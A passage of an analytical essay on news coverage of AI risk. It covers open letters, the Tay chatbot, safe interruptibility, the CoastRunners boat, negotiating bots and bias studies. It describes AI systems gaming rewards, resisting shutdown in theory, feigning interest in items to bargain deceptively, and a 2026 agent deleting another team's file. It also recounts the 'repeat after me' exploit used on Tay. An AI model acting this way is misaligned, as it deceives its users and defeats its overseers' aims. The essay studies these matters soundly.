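In the same survey, Nerlich found one expert, seemingly "a lone voice", who had tried to argue that a machine could be dangerous whether or not it had an inner life. In January 2015 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt told the *Guardian* that "dumb-smart" programs could threaten humanity if they ran on a large enough scale. He argued that a system can wreak havoc without reflecting on anything, as viruses such as Ebola do. In 2012, some tabloids had nicknamed a new Cambridge centre on existential risk the centre for "Terminator studies".

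### The open letters

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found, released an open letter on research priorities for AI. Researchers had agreed on its aims at a private conference in Puerto Rico. The letter's language was mild, and its most alarming word was "pitfalls". In the institute's own notice, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) described it as a call for work on making AI "robust and beneficial".

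One sentence in the letter came close to Wiener's point. *Elon Musk and scientists agree* quoted the signatories as wanting AI systems that "do what we want them to do". ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* paraphrased this as making robots "do just what we tell them to". This changed the meaning, because a paperclip machine does just what its owners told it to and still doesn't do what they want. The paraphrase made a letter that was partly about the danger of machines taking instructions literally sound like a demand for obedience.

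Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, a report for the technology news site CNET, with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", but conceded that it was decades away. A blog's copy of the report, *And just how do you stop every government or scientist* (2015), includes what appears to be the original photograph's caption. The photograph showed a four-legged robot called Charlie that might one day walk on the moon or, according to the caption, might be "a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction". *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) covered the same letter under a sober headline, but was also illustrated with a picture of a robot.

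The table compares these two reports with the *Independent* article and the *New York Times* story from 2009.

| Report | Headline | Picture | Danger in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 2009 | Scientists worry that machines may outsmart man | A robot recharging itself, "Servant now, master later?" | Crime, lost jobs and killing by robots; superintelligence mostly discounted |
| Hawking and colleagues, 2014 | Asks whether people take AI seriously enough | Stephen Hawking | Machines that nobody can control, for reasons not given |
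| Statt, 2015 | Experts sign a letter to protect mankind from machines | A robot that walks like an ape | Opens with a "sociopathic supercomputer" |
| *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus*, 2015 | Scientists urge a focus on safety | Roboy, a humanoid robot, at a trade fair | Opens with "dangers to society" |

Readers could not learn from these headlines or pictures that the problem might be a badly chosen goal. Three of the four pictures show robots, though neither Bostrom's argument nor the January letter depends on a machine having a body. Editors may have had no better picture available, since a robot is easier to photograph than an objective. But they chose to run the caption about humanity's destruction and the one in IFLScience about acting now "to prevent the creation of terminators".

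Several of the people involved complained about the coverage. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the journalist Erik Sofge accused reporters of lying about the letter. Victoria Krakovna, a founder of the institute, told Sofge she was alarmed that they had written almost entirely about superintelligence. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel and contributed to the letter, described the literal machine in ordinary language. He said that systems often receive "fairly high level goals", so researchers needed to make sure that the systems did not reach those goals in some dramatically unexpected way.

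Sofge overcorrected by presenting superintelligence as a marginal concern of the institute, and he had to add an update when Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The organisers did not entirely disown the alarming coverage, since Galef's notice includes CNET's report among its samples.

In July 2015 more than 1,000 researchers signed a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. *The Conversation* called them by the familiar name "killer robots". The letter was mainly about obedient machines, since these weapons could be dangerous while doing exactly what a commander wanted. But Musk and Hawking signed it too, and the same picture of an armed robot could illustrate it. Even careful reporters mixed up the different accounts of the danger. Two months earlier, Markoff (2015) had summarised the fears of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates as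 being about "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race" in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, a *New York Times* article meant to reassure people.

### Experts and AI risk on Twitter

The warnings of late 2014 seem to have changed what people associated with AI, at least on Twitter. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, examined Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to see when people began to connect AI with risk, and what kind of risk they meant. They used the theory of social amplification of risk, according to which people and institutions can make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on news of it.

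Neri and Cozman found that the risk people associated with AI was mostly existential, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Musk's "demon" remark and Hawking's interview both came in that quarter. With most technologies, public alarm follows an accident, as it did for nuclear power after Chernobyl. Because AI had caused no comparable disaster, Neri and Cozman concluded that the "real movers" were experts taking public positions.

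The timing supports them, but their data cannot rule out other influences, such as films or the rapid technical progress that had changed Selman's colleagues' minds. It is also generous to call Musk and Hawking "experts", since neither did AI research. Vassilis Galanos, who studied government reports from the period, called such people "prestigious commentators". A writer in Scientific American traced the warnings by Hawking, Musk and Gates to Tegmark's initiative, so they were partly a single campaign rather than independent conclusions.

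Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared tweets about AI by specialists and general users. Both groups were positive overall, but the specialists' tweets were more negative and were shared less often. A later version, *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017), drew on about two million tweets collected by hashtag. People who use hashtags about AI are unusually interested in it, so neither study measured what the public believed.

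The studies also don't show what motive people imagined the machine would have. Someone who tweeted in December 2014 that AI might end the human race could have been thinking of a paperclip maximizer, Skynet, or Hawking's contest between species. Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* found a growing fear of losing control of AI in the *New York Times*, and that fear could also have reflected any of these ideas.

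### Do the warnings project human drives onto machines?

In 2015, answering a question that the website Edge put to nearly 200 writers and scientists, Steven Pinker objected that fears of AI project "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He added that AI might just as easily develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a related case in November 2014, in a short essay that called AI a tool and not a threat. He argued that people were mistaking progress in narrow skills, such as recognising images, for progress towards a machine with intentions. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing in the next few hundred years.

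Both objections work well against Musk's demon and CNET's sociopath, but less well against the paperclip machine, because its makers gave it its only goal. Brooks's doubt about timing still applies, since nobody in 2014 could build a machine that planned well enough to resist its owners.

Michael Shermer, the sceptic and Scientific American columnist, tried to extend the objection to paperclips. He argued that saying a computer will "want" to turn the world into paperclips implies that it has emotions. He cited the science writer Michael Chorost, who thought that a machine with wants would also respond to rewards and punishments, so humans could discipline it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* answers the first part. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that it pursues a target, and its lack of feelings makes it no less dangerous to the person it is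 chasing. Deep Blue "wanted" to win in the same limited sense. Threatening to switch off a paperclip machine would discipline it only as long as the threat was believable, which is the situation Bostrom had described in the treacherous turn.

Pinker made a better objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that a machine brilliant enough to take over the world would be unlikely to misunderstand a simple request. This weakens the cruder versions of the story. Bostrom's answer was that the machine might understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. People do something similar when they use a loophole in a tax law whose purpose they know. Whether real systems would behave this way depends on how people build them, and in 2015 neither side could settle the question with an experiment.

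Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle and had been on the 2009 panel, objected to the coverage. He argued in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. He had asked fellows of the AAAI when they thought it would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

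Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. They pointed out that the same figures could have produced the headline that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had asked about danger in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. However, only 29 of the 100 had answered, and people who worry about a subject may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

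Etzioni's figures do support the more modest conclusion that, if superintelligence is many decades away, a newspaper may be misleading its readers about what is urgent by giving it more space than present problems. Dafoe and Russell answered that most people accept the need to prepare for climate change although its worst effects are also decades away. The comparison is fair in that respect, but climate scientists could already measure the warming, while the evidence about superintelligence consisted of arguments and opinion surveys.

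Dafoe and Russell wrote that, despite what the media had suggested, the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They said it came from running an optimising process more intelligent than the people who had specified its objectives, with results that might be unpredictable and irreversible. They credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960. In a response printed below theirs, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still disagreed with them about many of the details, but he accepted that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

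## News stories about real AI systems, 2016 to 2019

While Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell argued about machines that nobody had built, reporters were also covering small working programs that chatted on Twitter, collected apples in a video game or negotiated over a few toys. None could have threatened the human race. Their makers had published each program's purpose and how it worked, so anyone can compare the headlines with what happened.

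### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated how Americans aged 18 to 24 talk. The company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016), an article in *Fortune*, reported that within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, including one that denied the Holocaust. Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a "coordinated effort by some users" to abuse it.

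The easiest way to abuse Tay was to have it repeat offensive text. According to IFLScience, the bot sent back whatever followed the words "repeat after me" in a message, and it had no filter for bigotry. But Jezebel's *How Microsoft’s teen Twitter bot turned into a racist nightmare* pointed out that Tay had clearly composed some of the offensive tweets itself. For example, when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, its reply called Hitler "the inventor of atheism". It was unclear to outsiders how much of this came from Tay's day on Twitter and how much from the text its makers had given it beforehand.

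Headlines described Tay as if it had a character. *Fortune*'s said it had turned into a racist, and Ingram's opening sentence said that it "quickly turned to the dark side". The German broadcaster DW called it "a racist machine" in a headline, though the report itself described Tay as parroting other people's remarks. The title of WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) joked about machines that want to rule, but the text explained that chatbot makers usually block certain words and that Microsoft apparently hadn't.

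Other outlets blamed people from the start. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) described users corrupting "an innocent AI chatbot", which still treats Tay as a kind of child but attributes the harm to those who taught it. IFLScience told readers more bluntly that Tay was not a robot that had read racist texts and believed them. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for this kind of attack.

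Tay is therefore mostly a story about a machine that did what it was told, and many reporters presented it that way in the text below the headline. In 1963 Lee had found that hardly any Americans understood the principle of "garbage in, garbage out", of which Tay was an unusually vivid example. Some of Tay's replies fit this account less well, because no user or programmer had chosen the words. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, used the term "symbiotic agency" for this sort of behaviour, which a program and its users produce together.

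### The "big red button"

Ten weeks later, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, a Google-owned AI company, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University published "Safely Interruptible Agents", a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Orseau and Armstrong asked what such a program would learn from being interrupted.

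Orseau and Armstrong's example was a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. Suppose a trip outside earns 10 points, sorting earns 6, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. Trips outside then average 5 points, so the robot learns to stay in and neglect the more important job, even though its owners only meant to keep it dry. A more capable machine with the same reward might learn to disable the switch. One that earned more by being interrupted might learn to provoke interruptions, which Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to prevent.

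Orseau and Armstrong proposed making the program learn as though interruptions did not happen. Some standard methods nearly do this already. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of an action from the best move available afterwards, even if the program makes a different move. The robot would still value a trip outside at 10 points on days when a person stops it from picking up the box, because picking up the box is still the best next move. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in their sense and that another common method needs only a small change to become so.

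The BBC reported on the 2016 paper "Safely Interruptible Agents" under the headline "Google developing kill switch for AI". *Newsweek* wrote in its headline that Google's "big red button" could save the world from AI. Neither headline mentioned a motive, but a reader who hears that the world needs saving from a machine will probably imagine one that has turned against it. The researchers were partly responsible, because their abstract described an operator pressing "the big red button" and an agent disabling it.

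Both headlines also misidentified the problem. Orseau and Armstrong were working on how to stop a program from learning to treat an off switch as an obstacle. Building the switch is easy, and the robot in the example already had one. Their paper contained definitions and proofs but no device. The BBC's article was more measured than its headline, since it included Orseau's view that concern was sane but that the state of knowledge gave no reason for worry yet. The danger in the paper was that a machine pursuing points literally would resist being switched off because it would lose points, as with Bostrom's paperclips.

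### "Aggressive" apple pickers

In February 2017 DeepMind published *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a study in which two programs gathered apples, shown as green dots on a small grid. Picking an apple earned one point, and the apple grew back after a while. Each program could also fire a beam, and a program hit twice disappeared from the game for a set time. Firing and hitting earned no points.

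Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit removed a player, then trained the players for 40 million steps. The players learned to fire often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for longer, and fired less when apples were plentiful. Firing helps more when apples are scarce. In an invented example, a field yields 10 apples in 100 moves. Two players who share it get five each, but a player who spends a few moves removing the other may get nine. If apples grow back faster than two players can pick them, every shot wastes a move.

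*ScienceAlert*'s headline said that Google's new AI had learned to become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations. The article began with a warning from Stephen Hawking and a reminder of Skynet. *WIRED*'s British edition also used "highly aggressive", and said this happened when the AI "feels like it's about to lose". The two AI players had no measure of losing. Each was a small neural network that estimated how many points would follow from each of eight possible actions, and neither was trained to beat the other's score.

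The vocabulary came from the paper itself. Leibo and colleagues called the rate of firing "aggressiveness" throughout. They also wrote of "greed" and "fear", which in game theory are names for inequalities between payoffs. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who betray each other get 1 each, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with none. "Greed" means that 4 is more than 3, and "fear" means that 1 is more than 0. Specialists know that these terms don't refer to feelings, but in a newspaper the words keep their ordinary meaning.

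The paper corrected this by stating that the "only potential motivation for tagging is competition over the apples". In a second game, two wolves hunted one prey, and both earned points if they were close together when it was caught. They learned to cooperate more as the reward for hunting together grew. DeepMind found that larger networks fired more in the apple game but cooperated more in the wolf game, so the results did not support the idea that cleverer machines are nastier. *The Verge* covered both games fairly in a headline about pitting AI against AI to see "if they fight or cooperate".

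The account of the ambitious machine fits the alarming headlines, but none of the three accounts fits the experiment well. The players pursued points by unfriendly means, as a literal machine would, but the researchers had foreseen this and had put the beam in the game to find out when the players would use it.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

The most widespread of these stories began with a June 2017 study of bargaining by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory. They described programs that divided up a small collection of books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each program had its own values for the items and couldn't see the other's. The researchers first trained the programs to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had them practise against each other, rewarding each program only for the value of the items it ended up with.

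When both programs kept learning during practice, their English became garbled. One wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told *Fast Company* that the reward gave the programs no reason to stick to English. He suggested that repetition could work as a code, with a word said five times meaning a request for five of an item. Facebook wanted bots that could talk to people, so the team held one program fixed while the other learned, which kept the conversation close to English.

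In July, *Fast Company* asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand. By the end of the month, other outlets were reporting that Facebook had done so. The technology site BGR ran the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The *Independent* reported that Facebook had shut down its "robots" after they began talking in a language of their own, and *The Sun* cited a professor who thought the same behaviour could be lethal in military robots. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had quarrelled in public that week over whether AI was dangerous, which gave editors another reason to run the story.

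This story fit the ambitious account, but readers supplied almost every part of it themselves. They could infer that two machines with a private language had something to hide, and that the engineers had shut them down out of fear. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He pointed out that researchers change the settings of an experiment all the time, and that by the newspapers' standard they shut down an AI whenever they stop a job on a computer. Gizmodo and the fact-checking site Snopes published corrections within days, and the BBC ran an article about how the story had spread.

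The corrections established that nobody panicked, but most readers would have learned less from them about why the English broke down. The breakdown was a good small example of a literal machine, because the researchers wanted good bargains in readable English but rewarded only the bargains. The paper also had an example that most headlines left out. Some of the programs learned to feign interest in an item they did not value, so that they could later give it up as a concession. Nobody had programmed that trick, and it is closer than garbled English to the treacherous behaviour people worry about.

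### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's boat race was the clearest public example of specification gaming in these years, and it caused none of this alarm. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described a program that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a video game in which boats race around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and used the score as the reward.

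The program began by trying moves more or less at random and repeated those that earned points. It eventually found a lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after a boat knocked them over. By turning in a wide circle, it could hit all three just as they came back. Suppose racing normally collects 100 targets in the time available, and one circle in the lagoon takes a fortieth of that time. Forty circles would collect 120 targets, so a program that compares only the totals will stay in the lagoon. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

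The mistake was using the score as a stand-in for winning. DeepMind's 2020 survey treats the targets as a "shaping" reward, which means small rewards meant to help a learner towards a distant goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they follow a particular mathematical form. Roughly, the designer gives every position a value and rewards the boat for the change in value as it moves. A boat that gained 30 points by moving forward would lose 30 by coming back, so any full circle would earn no points overall.

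That repair is easy to see once someone has watched the boat. OpenAI proposed methods for cases where the designers don't know in advance what will go wrong. A program could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would finish the race, or people could rate its attempts as it learned. It might also work out from many similar games what players usually try to do. Clark and Amodei noted that with this last method, a program that had practised on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might also treat leaving a real road as minor.

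The *New York Times* reported on the boat in August 2017, two weeks after the Facebook story, in an article by Cade Metz headed "Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves". Metz wrote that the boat "went point-crazy" and was too interested in the green objects on the screen. The language is lively, but it correctly attributes the boat's behaviour to the pursuit of points. The article also described how researchers used human feedback to correct such behaviour, and it needed no later correction. It had advantages the other stories lacked, because Amodei had demonstrated the boat to Metz in person and a video made the mistake obvious in a few seconds.

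In a later retelling by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, the program decides not to "bother with that nicety" of crossing the finish line. The program had no concept of a finish line, so it could not have ignored one out of laziness, as this wording suggests.

### How specification gaming became popular

In October 2017 Frank Lantz, who directed New York University's centre for game design, released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game based on Bostrom's paperclip example. The player takes the role of a machine that follows its goal literally. *WIRED* reported 450,000 players in the first 11 days.

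The game starts with a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the clips, buys wire and machines, and earns "trust" from human owners, who reward success with more computing power. The player can also earn trust by solving human problems, and curing male baldness earns more than achieving world peace. All of this helps the player make paperclips. Once the player has enough computing power, a fleet of hypnotic drones ends human control, and the player spends the rest of the game turning the earth and then the universe into paperclips.

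*Universal Paperclips* has no villain, and its graphics are mostly text and numbers. Players do terrible things because they want to see a number go up, which is about as close as a person can come to the motive in Bostrom's argument. Nobody measured what players learned from the game, and people who choose a game about an AI making paperclips may well have heard the argument already.

Victoria Krakovna, who had complained about coverage of the 2015 letter and now worked at DeepMind, published a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018 and invited others to add to it. The list collected cases scattered through decades of technical papers and anecdotes. In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to breed simulated creatures that moved fast, and some grew very tall and fell over. Tom Murphy's program for playing Nintendo games paused *Tetris* for ever when it was about to lose. In a contest of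 noughts and crosses on an endless board, one program chose squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

*WIRED* used the collection that August in "When Bots Teach Themselves to Cheat". "Cheat" suggests a player who knowingly breaks the rules, but the creature that fell over had no rule against falling. Still, the word draws attention to the gap between the task and the score, whereas "aggressive" and "kill switch" suggested to readers that the machine had a bad temper.

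Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who blogs about the odd things neural networks produce, probably brought these examples to a larger general audience than any other writer. In a 2019 TED talk, and in her book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, published that November, she told the story of the falling robots and explained that the danger was that AI would do "exactly what we ask it to do", not that it would rebel. She also described a network that had learned to recognise tench, a kind of fish, by looking for human fingers, because most of its training photographs showed anglers holding their catch.

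Wiener had said much the same about the monkey's paw, but he and Bostrom feared a machine so capable that nobody could stop it in time. Shane compared existing systems to an earthworm, or at most a honeybee, and argued that they cause trouble because they understand so little. A reader could finish the book understanding badly stated goals very well and conclude that better AI would fix them. The boat that circled the lagoon suggests otherwise, because a less capable system would have been worse at circling.

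### Biased algorithms and who was to blame

Some stories were about errors in software already in use, rather than rebellion or paperclips. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", by Julia Angwin and colleagues. It examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants with no new charges, the program had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk.

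The article was about people, although its headline blamed a machine. A company called Northpointe sold the program and kept its calculations secret. The questionnaire had no question about race, but it included one about whether a defendant's parents had been to jail. Judges saw the scores at sentencing. Readers angered by the article could blame a supplier, a court or a police force, and could demand an audit or a different law.

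Northpointe replied that its scores were fair, because a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for black and white defendants. Academics soon showed that both sides could be right. In the table's invented example, 60% of the people labelled high risk in each group are later arrested, as are 20% of those labelled low risk.

| Group of 100 people | Later arrested | Labelled high risk | Labelled high risk but not arrested | Share of those not arrested who had the high-risk label |
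|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 70 | 28 of 52 | 54% |
| B | 28 | 20 | 8 of 72 | 11% |

The label means the same thing in each group, as Northpointe said of its scores, but innocent members of group A are far more likely to receive it, as ProPublica complained. When the groups have different arrest rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both ideas of fairness. Somebody has to choose between them, and the program can't be blamed for that choice. Arrests are also a poor record of crime if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so the data may be partly at fault.

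Later reports spread the blame in similar ways. In October 2018 Reuters revealed that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for sorting job applications. The program had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it repeated the pattern in that data by marking down CVs that contained the word "women's". *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that newspapers covered widely that year, tested commercial programs that classified people's sex from photographs. The least accurate one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and the blame fell on the companies that had sold such programs without checking them.

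These stories are closest to the account of the obedient machine, since the harm traces back to human decisions. One was also a clear case of a badly chosen goal. In October 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. Its makers wanted to find the sickest people but had it predict medical costs. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked the black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the share of black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. As in the boat race, the program was given a substitute for the real aim. The *Washington Post* and others accurately reported the result as racial bias, which told readers who had been harmed. Their coverage was less clear that the program had done its assigned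 task well, and that the same mistake could happen where race played no part.

### Cheating rates in 2026

By 2026 researchers were measuring specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in AI agents that businesses use for real work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one case an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. This resembles the boat case, with free space in place of points. But the boat had no knowledge of its makers' intentions, whereas METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described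 models that exploited faults in scoring code while showing they were aware that users would not want this. Other cases may be misunderstandings. Hoang's *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Astra was told that a chess match would test its ability. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts, but in none of five when Hoang defined ability as the model's own reasoning. Cheating rates alone do not reveal motive, because they can count both agents that misread the task and agents that understood it and gamed the score anyway.

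## What the studies of news coverage counted

From 2017 onwards, several groups of researchers tried to measure how often newspapers described dangerous machines and what else they wrote about AI, which the stories about Tay, the paperclip machine and Facebook's bots don't show. The researchers read or searched coverage going back as far as 1956 and recorded its subjects, its tone, and the benefits and risks it mentioned. None of them reported how many articles blamed a human mistake, how many a machine's own desires and how many a badly stated goal. Any comparison of the obedient, ambitious and literal machines therefore has to use categories that the researchers drew up for other purposes.

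### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published the first of these counts, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2017. They collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and picked out every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which gave them just over 8,000. Three online workers rated how closely each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

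Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Both kinds became much more common after 2009, as the newspaper wrote more about AI. The ratio is approximate, because the workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic.

The share of articles about AI that mentioned concern about losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Such mentions were still rare: Fast and Horvitz found only 231 in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. That is under 3% of the 8,000 paragraphs. The share among paragraphs about AI was probably a little higher, since some of the 8,000 contained the word "robot" but had little to do with AI.

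However, the figure of 231 comes from a loose counting rule, because a tick from only one of the three workers was enough. Fast and Horvitz had tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI. Of the paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked, 81% expressed the concern. Requiring two ticks removed every false alarm but also lost 41% of the genuine cases. If the workers were equally accurate about loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine.

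Even a perfect count would not have separated stories about ambitious machines from stories about machines that pursue their assigned goals too literally. The definition given to workers covered humans losing control of powerful AI systems, "e.g., Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". In the film *Ex Machina*, a humanoid robot deceives a man so that it can escape from its maker's house. Both examples suggest a machine with ambitions, and they may have made workers quicker to mark stories of that kind. But the definition also fits a paperclip machine that blocks its off switch, so workers would have had to put that story in the same category as Skynet.

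Coverage of a machine that follows its instructions too literally could also have fallen under another heading, "absence of appropriate ethics". Fast and Horvitz illustrate this heading with a 2015 passage saying that Musk and Hawking worried about machines that make decisions but "don't have morality". A reader could take that to mean either a system whose only goal is to make paperclips or a murderous robot.

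A paragraph that raised the possibility of danger counted towards the rise in fear, even if neither the journalist nor anyone quoted believed in the danger. One of the examples of growing fear comes from the newspaper's 2009 report on the Asilomar meeting, where most of the researchers doubted that machines would escape human control.

To check whether the trend was limited to one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained software on the workers' answers and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Talk of losing control rose there too. They also searched the short summaries the *Times* keeps of its articles from 1956 to 1986. Only 40 mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. In the 1950s "robot" usually meant a missile, one of which was called "the almost human robot of the skies", and in the 1960s and 1970s it usually meant a spacecraft.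 The first article about AI taking jobs came in the early 1980s. A search for these words would have missed most of what the paper printed about "electronic brains" and computers in Wiener's day, so it is weak evidence of how the *Times* had treated his warning.

### From a third of the news to one article in 260

Later researchers looked at more newspapers and used finer categories. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, sampled 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Three graduate students coded each article's main topic, the risks and benefits it mentioned, and how specifically it discussed them.

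Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 articles, and science and technology was the main topic of 96. A threat was the main topic of 34, or 8.5%, and half of those also mentioned a benefit. Science fiction was the main topic of another 15. Company representatives were the most common sources, appearing in 64.7% of articles, while scientists appeared in 29.1%. At least one benefit was mentioned in 52.9% of the articles, and at least one risk in 47.6%. The risks mentioned most often were that the technology didn't work well, would take jobs and would invade privacy.

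The specificity scores come closest to showing whether newspapers explained the danger. Chuan and colleagues found that articles were most specific about misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs, privacy and technical shortcomings. They were vaguer about threats to human existence, AI as a "runaway train" and risks nobody could foresee. Misuse is easy to describe specifically because the machine does what a person wants. A journalist writing specifically about a runaway machine has to explain why it would run away, and the low scores suggest that few did, though an article could also score low by giving a clear motive but no details of what would happen.

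*From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, found alarm to be much more common. Obozintsev examined 64 items from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *USA Today* and CNN, dated 2007 to 2017, all with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening, and looked for eight frames that other researchers had developed for science news. The most common frame was social progress, in 43 items (67%), followed by "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science", in 21 (33%).

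The Pandora's box figure is not very reliable. A second coder, who checked a fifth of the items, agreed with Obozintsev about this frame more than 80% of the time, but much of that agreement may have been chance. Two coders who each randomly marked a frame as absent from nine items in ten would agree on about 82% of all items. The frame also covered very different fears. Obozintsev's examples include Musk's prediction that AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war and experts' fear that automated weapons would become harder for people to control.

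Of these researchers, only Obozintsev counted fictional machines. Nine of the 64 items mentioned one, and five of the nine used the Pandora's box frame. The *Terminator* films came up four times, usually in articles about autonomous weapons, and HAL three times, usually in articles about computers that might talk or think like people. The journalists seem to have chosen the fictional machine that looked or sounded most like the one in the news, whatever its motive in the story. Obozintsev then tested the two most common frames in an experiment with students.

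At the other extreme, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found hardly any alarm. It used software to search 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. The software looked for four frames: a race between countries or companies, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Only 2.6% of the AI articles used any of them. The killer robots frame appeared 480 times, or about once in every 260 AI articles. Its share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, the year of the open letter on autonomous weapons, when it was almost as common as the race frame. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four.

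The killer robots frame covered more than weapons. The software counted any article that mentioned AI and at least one term from a list that included "autonomous weapons", "laws of war", "human control", "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". It would therefore have put Skynet, Bostrom's paperclip machine and a drone that obeys its commander in the same category. Articles in this frame mentioned Elon Musk, who had warned about both superintelligence and weapons, more often than anyone else.

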